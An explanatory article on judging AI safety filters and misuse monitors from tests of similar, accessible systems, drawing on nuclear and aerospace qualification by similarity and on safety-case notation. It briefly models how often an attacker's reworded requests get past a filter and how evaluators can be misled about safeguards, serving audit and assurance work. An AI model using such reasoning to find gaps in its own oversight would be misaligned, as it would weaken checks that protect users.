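# Surrogate evidence for safeguards that evaluators cannot inspect

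## What is surrogate evidence, and when do evaluators need it?

A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a system. Examples include a filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI model, a monitor that searches usage logs for signs of abuse, and an interlock that stops a machine when someone opens its door. Evaluators normally want to test the safeguard itself. Sometimes they cannot, because its owner does not give them access or nobody has built it yet, so they test something related instead.

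The *target* is the safeguard that an evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about but cannot test or inspect directly. The *surrogate* is the accessible item that the evaluator tests instead. *Surrogate evidence* consists of the results of such tests when someone uses them to support a claim about the target. An *equivalence claim* states that the surrogate and target are alike in every respect that matters to the property being claimed. Two filters may run at the same speed but differ widely in what they let through, so a test of the surrogate can answer a question about the target's speed without showing what the target lets through.

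The inference behind surrogate evidence is old and has several established names, though "surrogate evidence" is not a standard term. Engineers call it *qualification by similarity* when they accept equipment as fit for use because similar equipment has passed tests or survived in service. Kana and Pomerening's 1988 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Similarity Principles for Equipment Qualification by Experience*, calls the item with the known record the reference equipment and the item awaiting approval the candidate equipment. It distinguishes physically identical items, which respond to shaking and function in the same way across the whole range of frequencies of interest, from physically similar items, which do so only approximately and within a specified band. According to Bandyopadhyay's *Guidelines for Seismic Qualification by Experience in ALWRs*, the standard endorsed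 by the Commission allows the method, with data from past earthquakes or vibration tests. Makers of military and aerospace electronics use the same name when they replace a part or move a design to a new platform, sometimes in the hope of avoiding new tests, as André notes in *Qualification by Similarity*.

Logicians call reasoning from surrogate evidence an analogical argument, and some writers on safety assurance call the step from one item to another a substitution. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models lets a developer compare a model with a similar model that has already been assessed.

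### A public filter, a restricted product and an internal monitor

In the example used throughout, a developer runs a public AI service with a filter that screens each request before it reaches the model and blocks those that look dangerous. An evaluator can open an account and send the filter any requests they like. The developer also supplies a restricted product to selected customers and says that it uses the same filter. Inside the company, a monitor searches the filter's logs for patterns of misuse across many conversations. The evaluator has no access to the restricted product or the monitor, so they must work out what, if anything, tests of the public filter show about each.

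The arrangement is invented, but evaluators can face the same difficulty in practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may keep some dangerous systems for internal use, or give certain customers versions with fewer guardrails. Outsiders can then learn only a limited amount from testing public products.

The two targets in the example require different reasoning. The filter in the restricted product does the same job as the public filter, so it at least makes sense to claim that the two are equivalent, and someone could check that claim. The monitor does a different job, and tests of the filter are relevant to it only through the logs. Those tests may show what kind of record reaches the monitor, but even a complete and accurate record does not prove that the monitor raises an alarm.

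### Why a safeguard may be out of reach

Commercial secrecy is the most familiar obstacle. Developers worry that an auditor with deep access could leak a model or the trade secrets behind it, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) takes this concern seriously. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

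For safeguards, security is probably the better reason for refusal. The details an evaluator needs to judge a filter, such as which phrasings get past it, would also help an attacker defeat it. Developers already withhold details of how they expect people to misuse their models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Neither obstacle always rules out direct access. Casper and colleagues compare AI auditing with nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 on-site inspectors, and with financial auditing, where contracts bind auditors to confidentiality. They argue that secure rooms, controlled remote interfaces and legal duties could reduce the risk of a leak to roughly the level that a developer's own employees pose. If that is right, before settling for a surrogate, an evaluator should find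 out whether direct access is impossible or whether nobody has arranged it.

Contracts do not help when a test destroys the thing being tested. An engineer can prove that a fuse works by blowing it, but that fuse can no longer protect a circuit. Confidence in the fuses left in service therefore rests on tests of others from the same batch.

Evaluators are also short of time. The EU Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or re-run tests that failed. This makes it tempting to rely on old results for an earlier version.

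Evaluators have to rely on surrogate evidence when a safeguard exists only as a plan. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe the equivalent problem for the capabilities of AI models. Evaluators can interact with existing models but can only infer what future ones will do. Barnett and Thiergart consider such forecasts unreliable. These forecasts assume that milder warning signs will appear before a dangerous capability, early enough for evaluators to notice them, but a single cause might produce both at once. The argument applies in part to safeguards, since a planned filter will have to withstand attacks that use tools that do not yet exist.

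### What each level of access leaves hidden

A safeguard can be out of reach in different ways. Casper and colleagues divide access to an AI system into four types, three for the system itself and one for the information around it. Charnock and colleagues build on this division and say where access to filters fits. The last column of the table follows from the definitions.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What usually stays hidden |
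|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs | Filters as separate parts; monitors that do not alter the output |
| Grey-box | Also see some internals, such as activations (the model's intermediate values), output probabilities or a filter's verdicts | How a filter reaches its verdicts; monitors that work later from logs |
| White-box | Examine the whole system, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and retrain it | Staff procedures, account checks and monitors outside the system |
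| Outside-the-box | Read code, documentation, training data, deployment details or internal test results | Whether the safeguards behave as the documents describe |

The black-box row matters most for the public filter, because the evaluator sees only that a request failed and not which part of the service stopped it. Suppose the evaluator sends 1,000 dangerous requests and gets harmful answers to 30. The filter may not have stopped all of the other 970, because the model behind it may refuse requests too. If the model refused 300 that the filter had let through, the filter stopped only 670, or 67 per cent rather than 97. Now suppose the restricted product combines an identical filter with a model that refuses nothing. It would give harmful answers to 330 of the same requests. An evaluator who expected the restricted product to give only 30 harmful answers would be wrong by a factor of eleven,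 even though the two filters are equivalent.

Modest extra access would expose the mistake. If the evaluator could switch the filter on and off, which Charnock and colleagues count as an enriched form of black-box access, they could run the same requests with and without it. If they could see the filter's verdicts, which the same scheme classes as grey-box access, they would get the count of 670 directly. Full white-box access in that scheme includes inspecting and testing the filter apart from the model. Access to the model's weights alone would not allow this, because a filter is often a separate program.

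Outside-the-box access gives evaluators documents about a system rather than the ability to query it. A developer may provide only a list of safeguards, from which the evaluator learns, for example, that an internal monitor exists. A fuller disclosure might add a filter's architecture, thresholds and measured error rates. This access is useful for surrogate evidence because it can cover a product the evaluator cannot query. An evaluator who has the threshold settings for both the restricted product's filter and the surrogate's can compare them without querying the restricted product.

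A statement about access has to specify both the system and the level of access, because complete white-box access to the public service does not give evaluators access to the restricted product.

### Direct tests, surrogate tests and the developer's word

Evaluators who lack deep access may use black-box tests of the target, tests of a surrogate, and statements by the developer. These three kinds of evidence support a conclusion in quite different ways, but they are easy to confuse in a report.

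A black-box test of the target is direct evidence, however little the evaluator sees of the system's internals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an AI audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. A test of a surrogate gives equally concrete evidence, but about a different system. A developer's assurance may well be true and useful, but it involves no test by the evaluator. For example, Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI assured METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results.

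Direct evidence can become surrogate evidence after the test. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the system that answered the queries is the one in use. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during a 20-day evaluation before release, so that the tested version no longer matches the one that customers receive. Even if the model stays the same, a developer can relax a filter's threshold, swap in another filter or route some users differently. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift. After such a change, the evaluator has surrogate evidence about the current system, possibly without knowing it.

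Evaluators also often rely on surrogate tests and the developer's word together. In the example, the evaluator has measured how often the public service blocks dangerous requests, but has only the developer's statement that the restricted product uses the same filter. Sending another 10,000 requests to the public service would make the measurement more precise, but would provide no further evidence that the two filters are the same.

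Brundage and colleagues build this difference into a proposed scale of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, auditors take a company's claims largely at face value. One level up, they rely mainly on direct evidence and check that the models they examine are the ones in use. Brundage and colleagues also describe "portfolio blindness", in which an audit shows that a company's flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. The finding about the flagship is true and misleads only when someone treats it as representative.

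### How close a surrogate stands to the target

Much depends on what the developer means by "the same filter". The phrase could describe any of the following relations, which run from the closest surrogate to the most distant:

1. **An identical copy.** Both products run the same version of the filter with the same settings.
2. **Another configuration.** The filter is the same program, but the restricted product sets a different threshold or applies it to different categories of request.
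3. **An earlier version.** The public service runs last year's filter and the restricted product its successor, or the other way round.
4. **A product with a shared component.** Both filters contain the same classifier (the program that sorts requests into safe and dangerous), and the developer has built different rules around it.
5. **A product from the same supplier.** The same company made both filters, perhaps with similar methods, and they have no known part in common.

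The further down the list a surrogate is, the more the evaluator has to show to support the equivalence claim. For an identical copy, the evaluator has to show that the copy is identical and runs under comparable conditions. For another configuration, the evaluator also has to account for the effect of the changed settings. Surrogates at the bottom of the list have little specific in common with the safeguard, so the evaluator is reasoning from the supplier's general competence. The internal monitor belongs there if it shares only its maker with the filter. Using the filter's logs doesn't make the monitor similar to the filter.

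The order can guide evaluators' work, but it can be wrong in particular cases. For example, an earlier version of the safeguard that differs from the target only by one error, since corrected, may predict the target better than the current version set to a much looser threshold.

Space engineering offers a precedent for this kind of grading. Engineers often reuse "heritage" hardware, which was designed for an earlier mission, and The Aerospace Corporation has published a matrix that rates such hardware by "Heritage Readiness Level". Space engineers have also used surrogates that were less similar to the flight hardware than they seemed. *Flight Unit Qualification Guidelines* (Welch, 2010) states as a basic tenet that the test article must sufficiently represent the flight design. Its list of typical failures includes differences between the tested and flown units, manufacturing changes that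 nobody checked against the original tests, and mistaken assumptions about reusing old hardware on new missions. Evaluators therefore need evidence even for a claim that a surrogate is "identical" to the real safeguard.

### Where the evidence goes: the safety case

Drawing a conclusion about safety from test results takes reasoning, which many safety-critical industries set out in a safety case. There, the people responsible for a system argue from evidence, step by step, that it is safe enough for a particular use and setting. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) identify four components. The objective defines "safe enough"; their illustration sets a limit of one in ten million per year on the probability that an AI system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it if they are true.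 Evidence such as test results supports those claims, and the scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are in place. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Critics object that a safety case can create false assurance because a sound one is very hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners consider it effective. In the running example, the claim might be that the restricted product's filter stops at least 95 per cent of a defined set of dangerous requests. The evaluator's results concern the public filter, so they cannot support that claim unless the argument also includes a claim that the two filters match, backed by its own evidence.

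## How do engineers qualify equipment from tests on similar equipment?

Engineers have long had to justify claims that two pieces of equipment match, and earthquake engineers in the nuclear industry have a particularly detailed method for doing so. By the late 1980s, the industry had many test records for cabinets, panels and valves, along with data from real earthquakes, and it wanted to use these to avoid testing every new item from scratch. IEEE 344, the US standard that allows qualification by similarity, gave little guidance on how to do it. Kana and Pomerening wrote their report to provide that guidance.

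### Shaking, structure and response

In an earthquake, the floor shakes a cabinet, which shakes the devices inside it. Because the cabinet resonates at certain frequencies, a device halfway up may undergo several times the floor's acceleration. If the shaking is strong enough, a device malfunctions. For example, a relay may chatter, opening and closing when it should stay still. The method depends on the equipment's fragility level, the lowest level of floor shaking that causes a malfunction.

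Kana and Pomerening compare two items in three respects: the excitation, or shaking at the base; the physical structure; and the response, or motion at the point inside that matters. An engineer may qualify the candidate when any two of these compare favourably. The rule works because the three depend on one another. If a structure behaves linearly, so that twice the shaking produces twice the response, then at each frequency *f*:

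*response power(f) = H(f)² × excitation power(f)*

Here *H(f)* is the transfer function, the factor by which the structure amplifies motion at frequency *f*. Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If two cabinets receive the same shaking and amplify it equally, the devices inside them undergo the same motion. Engineers can also infer that two cabinets have the same amplification if the shaking they receive and the motion inside them are the same.

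Earlier practice required the test shaking to equal or exceed the required shaking at every frequency. Kana and Pomerening require this only in the band where the equipment is most likely to malfunction, and set looser limits elsewhere. They also require the two motions to have a similar overall character. To check this, they calculate how strongly each motion would drive a simple oscillator and divide the highest result by the motion's peak acceleration. With 5 per cent damping, the ratio is 10 for a steady sine wave but only about 2.6 for a broad random motion of the kind that US nuclear guidance specifies. The engineer must also compare the duration and direction of the shaking and the point where it enters the equipment.

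### Five steps to physical similarity

Comparing the structures takes five steps:

1. The engineer names the likeliest malfunction of the reference item and shows, from experience or by reasoning, that the candidate would malfunction in essentially the same way.
2. On each item, the engineer finds the critical location, the point whose movement is most likely to cause that malfunction.
3. The engineer establishes each item's transfer function from the base to the critical location, by test, analysis or experience. The essentials are the frequency of the peak, its height and its width. The width, measured where amplification has fallen to 0.7 of the peak, is twice the damping ratio times the frequency, so an item that resonates at 10 Hz with 5 per cent damping has a critical band 1 Hz wide.
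4. The engineer checks that the candidate's peak amplification is no larger than the reference's.
5. The engineer declares the two items similar within a stated range of frequencies, which runs from the bottom of the lower critical band to the top of the higher one.

The early steps depend most on judgement. An engineer who names the wrong malfunction will measure the wrong point, even if the measurements are accurate.

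The procedure depends little on what the equipment is for. Kana and Pomerening accept that an electrical cabinet and a valve could in principle meet their definition of physical similarity, although they expect most comparisons to involve items of the same general kind. By the same logic, two cabinets from one manufacturer could fail the comparison if one amplified shaking much more than the other.

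The method also requires some knowledge of the candidate. Engineers usually obtain its transfer function from a resonance search, in which they shake the item gently over a range of frequencies. The searches on instrument panels in the report used only 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration of gravity. Without such data, engineers have to estimate the function from the item's mass, stiffness and damping. They can therefore skip the severe test of the candidate, but they still need either a mild test or design data. The reference item's exact identity may stay confidential as long as the records are traceable, whereas for a hidden safeguard the confidential item is usually the candidate.

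### An illustrative case

The numbers in this example are invented. A reference panel holds a relay at its critical location, where the panel amplifies shaking by a factor of 4. The panel kept working in a test at 2 g, so the critical location withstood 8 g. Two candidate panels hold the same relay and must survive 2.2 g.

| | Reference | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak amplification | 4 | 3 | 5 |
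| Shaking at the base | 2 g (passed) | 2.2 g (required) | 2.2 g (required) |
| Shaking at the critical location | 8 g (withstood) | 6.6 g | 11 g |
| Result | | Qualifies | Does not qualify |

Candidate A qualifies because its relay would be subjected to 6.6 g, less than the 8 g the reference relay has already withstood. The five steps alone qualify a candidate only for the 2 g of shaking that the reference equipment passed, so qualifying Candidate A for the extra 0.2 g depends on this comparison of the relays' responses.

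Candidate B might still survive an earthquake. The reference panel passed its test, so the level at which it would have malfunctioned is unknown and could be well above 11 g. The evidence supports candidate B only up to 1.6 g at the base, which would subject its relay to 8 g.

These conclusions assume that the relay malfunctions because of peak acceleration, rather than displacement or stress. They also assume that amplification measured under gentle shaking holds under severe shaking, and that all three panels resonate at frequencies where the reference test was strong. If the reference resonates at 12 Hz and candidate A at 13 Hz, both with 5 per cent damping, their critical bands together run from 11.4 to 13.65 Hz, and the test must have been severe enough throughout that range. If candidate A resonated at 25 Hz instead, and the test contained little motion near that frequency, the 8 g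 result would not support qualifying it.

### Checks on panels and valves

Kana and Pomerening tried the method on a mathematical model before they turned to real equipment. The model had two connected masses, one for a cabinet and one for a device inside it, and they tested several combinations of natural frequencies with three earthquake motions. In one case the candidate's resonance spread beyond the permitted band, so the candidate did not qualify. The calculated accelerations supported this result, with about 7.4 g at the candidate's device compared with 6.3 g and 4.8 g at the devices in the two reference cases.

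A test confined to a narrow band of frequencies may not excite several resonances at once, so engineers treat it as evidence for only 70 per cent of the level it would otherwise support. Calculations with the model supported this reduction and showed that some random motions need it too. They also showed that it is not always obvious when an engineer can leave the reduction out.

The report checks the method on real equipment using records of past qualification tests. Two wall-mounted instrument panels served as references, with a shared critical band of about 13 to 14.5 Hz. The method was tested on a third panel, which stood on the floor and weighed over five times as much as either reference. Its transfer function was close enough to count as similar, with what the report calls "a slight stretch of the rules". The third panel passed a test at or below the level that the references supported,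 but a critical device malfunctioned in a harsher test. In the critical band, the shaking in the harsher test would drive a resonating object to about 30 g, compared with about 20 g at the level that the references supported.

A similar check was done on motor-operated valves, where the malfunction was a failure to open or close in time. Two valves served as references, with a shared band of about 9.5 to 15 Hz, and a third had a similar transfer function. The third valve had already passed its own test, which was more severe than the reference level at all but the highest frequencies, so approving it by similarity would have been correct.

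Both checks support the method, but two favourable cases from existing files are weak evidence. They cannot show how often the method would approve equipment that later fails. To estimate that rate, someone would have to shake many approved candidates until they malfunctioned.

In another example from the report, a local instrument panel 48 inches wide had passed a moderate test with working instruments installed, but one of its switches had malfunctioned in a stronger test. Engineers later shook a mock-up of the panel much harder, with dummy instruments installed. Kana and Pomerening scaled the mock-up's test down to 22 per cent before counting it as evidence for the real panel, because within the critical band the working instruments had withstood only about 2.4 g, while the mock-up had received up to 11 g. For two panels of other widths, which engineers had tested only as mock-ups, they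 scaled the tests down to 13 and 18 per cent. Engineers could learn from the mock-ups how the structures moved, but not whether a switch would work, because the instruments were dummies.

### Conditions that call for care

Kana and Pomerening urge "extreme care" in applying their results to other conditions. They assume in all their calculated cases that peak acceleration causes the malfunction. The comparison may also be misleading if several resonances interact, or if shaking in one direction causes movement in another. When the sensitive part is the device itself and not the structure that holds it, the engineer has to find the transfer function at the device. According to the report, qualification by experience uses more "justifiable judgment" than conventional methods do, and a qualification is only as accurate as its assumptions about the malfunction and its location.

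Engineers had already overlooked parts in a related field, the qualification of equipment against heat, pressure, radiation and ageing. According to *Use of similarity analysis to supplement early qualification work*, a conference paper from the late 1980s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry spent 1985 to 1987 questioning qualification work from earlier in the decade. A major problem was that engineers had not properly accounted for some subcomponents in equipment that had already been qualified. The paper proposes similarity analysis of the materials as a remedy, with acceptance criteria agreed between the Commission and the industry. The alternative was to requalify or replace the equipment, so the industry had a financial reason to favour similarity analysis.

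### The aerospace criteria

Spacecraft engineers use a list of required similarities instead of a calculation. Under the criteria in Welch, the reference unit must have qualified through its own tests, not by similarity to another unit, so that small differences can't add up to a large one over a chain of comparisons. The reference unit must also have flown or been representative of flight hardware, and it must have passed functional tests after its environmental tests without a waiver for poor performance. Its records must be available, including reports of failures and of changes that engineers made during testing.

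Experts then compare the two units in five categories.

| Category | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Function and performance | The units do similar jobs, and the reference met equal or greater demands on performance and operating life |
| Environment | The reference experienced shock, vibration, heat, radiation and other stresses at least as severe and as long |
| Design | The candidate is a minor variation, and its design requirements fall within those of the reference |
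| Manufacture | The same manufacturer made both in the same facility, with the same materials, tools, processes and quality control |
| Testing | The reference's tests cover everything the candidate needs, in a sequence and configuration that suit the candidate's use |

Engineers can generally replace a small part with an approved one of equal reliability without losing the claim of similarity, but adding or removing moving parts, glass, crystals, magnetic devices or power converters usually undermines it. Under the guidelines, a unit also needs requalification if the manufacturer moves production to another facility, even when the process has not visibly changed.

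The earthquake method has no such rule about factories, probably because its users have already identified the malfunction that worries them and can measure what leads to it. A spacecraft unit can fail in many ways that nobody has listed. Requiring the same factory and tools gives some protection against those failures, but also rules out many units that would have worked.

Welch notes that it is "not common" for a unit to qualify entirely by similarity, because parts become obsolete, facilities change and missions differ. Engineers usually carry out a delta qualification instead, analysing or testing only the differences from the qualified unit. If launch loads have risen, recalculating the safety margins may be enough, but a new supplier may call for new tests. The guidelines set no fixed rule for which differences need more work. Experts decide, and an independent review board approves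 their judgement. Even a unit that qualifies entirely by similarity still has to pass the routine acceptance tests for flight hardware.

For the restricted product in the running example, an evaluator could compare what the two filters do from a general description, but would need outside-the-box access for most of the list.

### Sealed digital devices

Many modern instruments contain software, and the nuclear industry calls these smart devices. A plant that buys one may know little about its software because the supplier keeps the design confidential. In *Harmonized Component Level Safety Demonstration*, Guerra, Fletcher and Chozos (2018) compared how Britain and Finland qualify such devices. The three, who all worked for the consultancy Adelard, reviewed both countries' rules, interviewed ten people from the British nuclear industry and its regulator, and drew partly on their own experience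 of assessing smart devices.

British assessors base the argument on two "legs". The first, production excellence, is evidence that the manufacturer developed the device to accepted standards, under a quality management system and with thorough testing. Nuclear operators gather this evidence with a shared questionnaire called Emphasis, which has around 400 questions, and the manufacturer has to support each answer with evidence. The second leg consists of independent confidence-building measures, such as an analysis of the finished software by people with no connection to the supplier.

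How much a supplier needs to disclose depends on how much reliability the plant wants to claim for the device. For modest claims, assessors may choose their techniques partly by what is feasible. For demanding claims, the British approach calls for assessors to see the full source code, circuit details and development process. A supplier that withholds this information can therefore limit the reliability the plant may claim. The interviews suggested that most claims are modest, with a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000. Some operators use several channels so that they need to claim less for any one device.

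A British assessment usually covers the device without reference to a particular use, so operators can exchange assessments, normally one for one, or sell them. The recipient reviews the technical work and checks that the device meets the needs of its own plant. All units with the same hardware and software version count as the same device, so the main uncertainty is whether the new use fits the conditions the assessment assumed.

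Finland has no such general qualification. Its regulator, STUK, requires every assessment to take account of the device's intended application. Finnish rules also require all qualification tests to be independent of the design and manufacture of the system, whereas a British assessment may include tests by the manufacturer.

In a theoretical case study, Guerra and colleagues worked out how much of a British assessment a Finnish plant could reuse. Material on the manufacturer's design process, quality management and version control would carry over well. Results on electromagnetic interference and operating conditions would help, but the plant would have to check them against its own requirements. The British assessment would not cover the Finnish plant's specific requirements for the device. Guerra and colleagues concluded that sharing was feasible if the parties could overcome technical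 and commercial obstacles, including confidentiality agreements with suppliers.

The British and Finnish approaches both depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. The interviewees expected manufacturers to put more effort into an assessment if it opened a wider market. An evaluator of AI safeguards could likewise use a questionnaire to obtain production evidence about a hidden filter, provided the developer had a reason to answer it and produce the supporting records.

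### When service experience earns credit

A device that has worked for years elsewhere seems to need less new evidence. In US aviation, certification credit for service history means that a product's record in use counts towards its approval. Research for the regulator, the FAA, recommends a minimum service history for software and electronic hardware. The researchers derived the figure from statistics for aircraft under Part 25 of the federal aviation rules, which covers large transport aeroplanes, but they expect it to transfer to other categories. The minimum would apply at every design assurance level. These levels set how rigorous development must be, based on the consequences of a failure.

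Meeting a recommended minimum does not entitle an applicant to credit. Ferrell and Ferrell's *Software Service History Handbook* states that its guidance is not FAA certification policy and refers applicants to their local certification office. Its companion, *Software Service History Report* (2002), carries the same notice.

A service record for an earlier software version is only surrogate evidence about the current one, and both countries in the nuclear comparison take versions into account. British assessors collect the manufacturer's data on returned devices and reported failures, which are not specific to one application, and may review field data more thoroughly later. By contrast, Finnish rules always require the plant operator to analyse operating experience, with more attention to the application. Returns data can understate a device's failures, since customers may discard a faulty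 unit without telling the manufacturer.

Another problem is that many safeguards rarely have to act. An interlock may go five years without anyone opening the door while the machine is running. Its record shows that it does not stop the machine needlessly, but gives little evidence of whether it would stop the machine in an emergency. Engineers therefore need to know how often a safeguard had to act and how anyone would have noticed if it had failed. Statistical methods can turn a safeguard's record, including that of earlier products, into a probability only if engineers have this information.

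### Why software resists the method

Engineers can compare panels because shaking varies in severity. A relay that withstands 8 g will normally withstand 6.6 g, so a severe test also covers milder conditions, and the 1.4 g difference is a safety margin. A small difference between two panels normally makes only a small difference to the shaking inside them, but a small change to software can greatly change how it behaves.

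A hypothetical pressure monitor should stop a machine whenever a reading exceeds 200. It stores each reading in a single byte, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. An engineer tests it at 250, and it stops the machine. A reading of 260 doesn't fit, so the byte wraps round and stores 4, and the monitor lets the machine run. The test at 250 was well above the limit but gave no assurance about slightly higher readings.

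A small change to code can have a large effect on what a program does. If a programmer types "less than" in place of "greater than" in the code for a pressure monitor, the monitor stops the machine at safe pressures and ignores dangerous ones. The two versions might share 99.9 per cent of their code, but no rule converts that figure into a limit on how differently they behave. Even unchanged code can fail under new conditions, as happened when engineers reused software in the Ariane 5 rocket and the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine.

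Kana and Pomerening recognise that the relationship between movement and malfunction can be a logical one that is difficult to express as an equation, so they check whether the equipment works during the test. This is enough when both panels contain the same relay and only the shaking differs, but it does not help when the logic itself may have changed.

The problem affects only some properties of a digital device. Its casing and circuit boards still shake and heat up like other hardware, so engineers can compare them in the usual way. Engineers can also measure some properties of software, such as memory use. An exact copy of a program, given the same inputs and starting conditions, should normally behave identically, which makes it a closer match than two physical panels can be. The problem arises when the copy is only nearly exact. Under the British approach, any change to a smart device's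 sensor or firmware (its built-in software) requires an impact analysis before a plant can use the new version. If the analysis shows that the change cannot affect a safety function, the old evidence for that function may still stand, but the argument then depends on tracing the effects of the change rather than on how small it was.

Software can have a margin when engineers can prove that one setting is always stricter than another. Suppose the public filter gives each request a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.7, while the restricted product uses the same scoring program but blocks those above 0.5. Given the same requests, the restricted product must block at least those that the public filter blocks. A test of the public filter therefore sets a minimum for the restricted product, much as the reference panel's 8 g did for candidate A. If the developer then retrains the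 scoring program, a request that used to score 0.9 may score 0.3, and the stricter threshold no longer guarantees that minimum.

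## How does a safety case justify the step from a tested item to an untested one?

A safety case that relies on a surrogate needs a step that leads from the tested item to the target. Specialists call this step *substitution*, and it turns a claim about one object into a claim about another. The name comes from Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that sets out a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, more specific claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived substitution and a few other standard steps, or blocks, from the structure of real cases. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, concretion makes a vague claim precise, calculation works out one value from others, and evidence incorporation attaches results to a claim.

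Later writers define the block in slightly different ways. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) refers to an "equivalent object", whereas Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, refer to a "similar object". The choice of word matters, because similarity settles nothing until someone has said how much of it is enough. With equivalence, the step has this form:

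- *Subclaim:* The surrogate has property P.
- *Side-claim:* The surrogate and the target are equivalent with respect to P.
- *Parent claim:* Therefore the target has property P.

Anyone who accepts the subclaim and the side-claim has to accept the parent claim. Tests of the surrogate support only the subclaim, so even perfect results leave the side-claim as doubtful as before. The two-of-three rule for earthquake equipment is a way to gather evidence for such a side-claim.

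Evidence that the tested item is safe is easy to confuse with evidence that the untested item matches it. *Trusta* (2023) describes a tool that uses language models to help write assurance cases, and it gives the model a sample substitution to imitate. The sample argument is that a new version of a system has the same safety features as the old one. Its evidence is the old version's safety certificate and documents meant to show that the features match. The certificate covers only the old version, so if the documents are wrong, it is no evidence that the new version is safe, however thorough the certifiers were.

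Published diagrams often omit the side-claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* does so for brevity, but says that a real safety case would have to state its side-claims and justify them.

### A match for one property only

A substitution made "with respect to P" supports conclusions only about P. If the restricted filter uses the public filter's scoring program with a stricter threshold, it will stop at least as large a share of dangerous requests as the public filter does. But a finding that the public filter wrongly blocks no more than 1 per cent of harmless requests doesn't carry over to the restricted filter, because the stricter threshold may block many more of them.

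As the example also shows, the argument requires only that if the surrogate has the property, the target has it too. The two need not be fully equivalent, and the target may have the property even if the surrogate lacks it. The restricted filter might stop 95 per cent of the dangerous requests even if the public one stopped only 80.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, describe a more general form of this argument, in which one property of one item ensures a possibly different property of another. An author can therefore build in a margin, for example by arguing from a 97 per cent success rate for the surrogate to a claim of only 95 per cent for the target. The author then has to explain in the side-claim why the known differences between the two could not lower the success rate by more than two percentage points.

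A safety case may need separate arguments for properties that sound alike, such as the share of dangerous requests a filter stops and the protection a product offers against a persistent attacker. Suppose the public service and the restricted product run the same filter, and each rewording of a dangerous request has an independent 3 per cent chance of getting through. The public service suspends an account after five blocked requests, so an attacker with one account has about a 14 per cent chance of success. If the restricted product allows 100 attempts, the chance is about 95 per cent.

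### A simulated power grid

Netkachova, Bloomfield and colleagues (2015) examine a side-claim closely in *Using Structured Assurance Case Approach to Analyse Security and Reliability*. They wanted to show that Nordic32, a reference design for a power network with 32 substations, would keep supplying its customers during cyber-attacks. Each customer had to have power at least 99 per cent of the time, and losses could not exceed 20 per cent of the network's nominal capacity. Live analysis of such a system is rarely possible, so they used a computer simulation of the network and the attacks instead.

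Their side-claim was that the simulation was equivalent to the real network. They split this into four narrower claims: that the model of the network represents the real one, that the model of how people use it is realistic, that the model of its environment (including the attackers) is adequate, and that the simulation software is trustworthy.

Netkachova and colleagues looked for evidence that the model of use was realistic and found that it was not. The model gave each load a constant power consumption, whereas real consumption rises and falls. They explain that power utilities, which lie outside the model, manage these fluctuations. More simulation would not have exposed the problem, because every ten-year run would have assumed the same constant consumption.

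### Side-claims and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a stricter form of CAE. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) requires the subclaims and the side-claim together to entail the parent claim. If they only "strongly suggest" it, Bloomfield and Rushby consider the step either fallacious or missing a claim. "The two filters are similar" would fail this test. The safety case author would have to state in what respect they match, and reviewers could then dispute it. The summary *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) is a little more lenient. It lets safety case authors keep a step that falls short of entailment if they flag it and take special care over it.

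An author can support a side-claim with its own argument and evidence, or leave it as an explicit assumption. Anyone who doubts it can attach a defeater, which is a claim that something is wrong at a particular point in the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle defeaters. Until someone investigates the defeater, the claim it targets counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the tree. If the investigation refutes the defeater, the original argument stands, and the exchange can stay in the file for later reviewers. If the investigation sustains it, the author must either change the case, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a residual risk, which is allowed only if the flaw is insignificant enough.

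These rules have a weak point when applied to surrogate evidence. The supporting software treats assumptions as true when it works out which claims are supported, so a developer could label "the two filters are equivalent" as an assumption and obtain a complete tree with no evidence for its most doubtful part. The method requires a justification for each assumption, but a person has to judge whether the justification is adequate. A reviewer who finds it inadequate can attach a defeater, which makes the top claim unsupported again.

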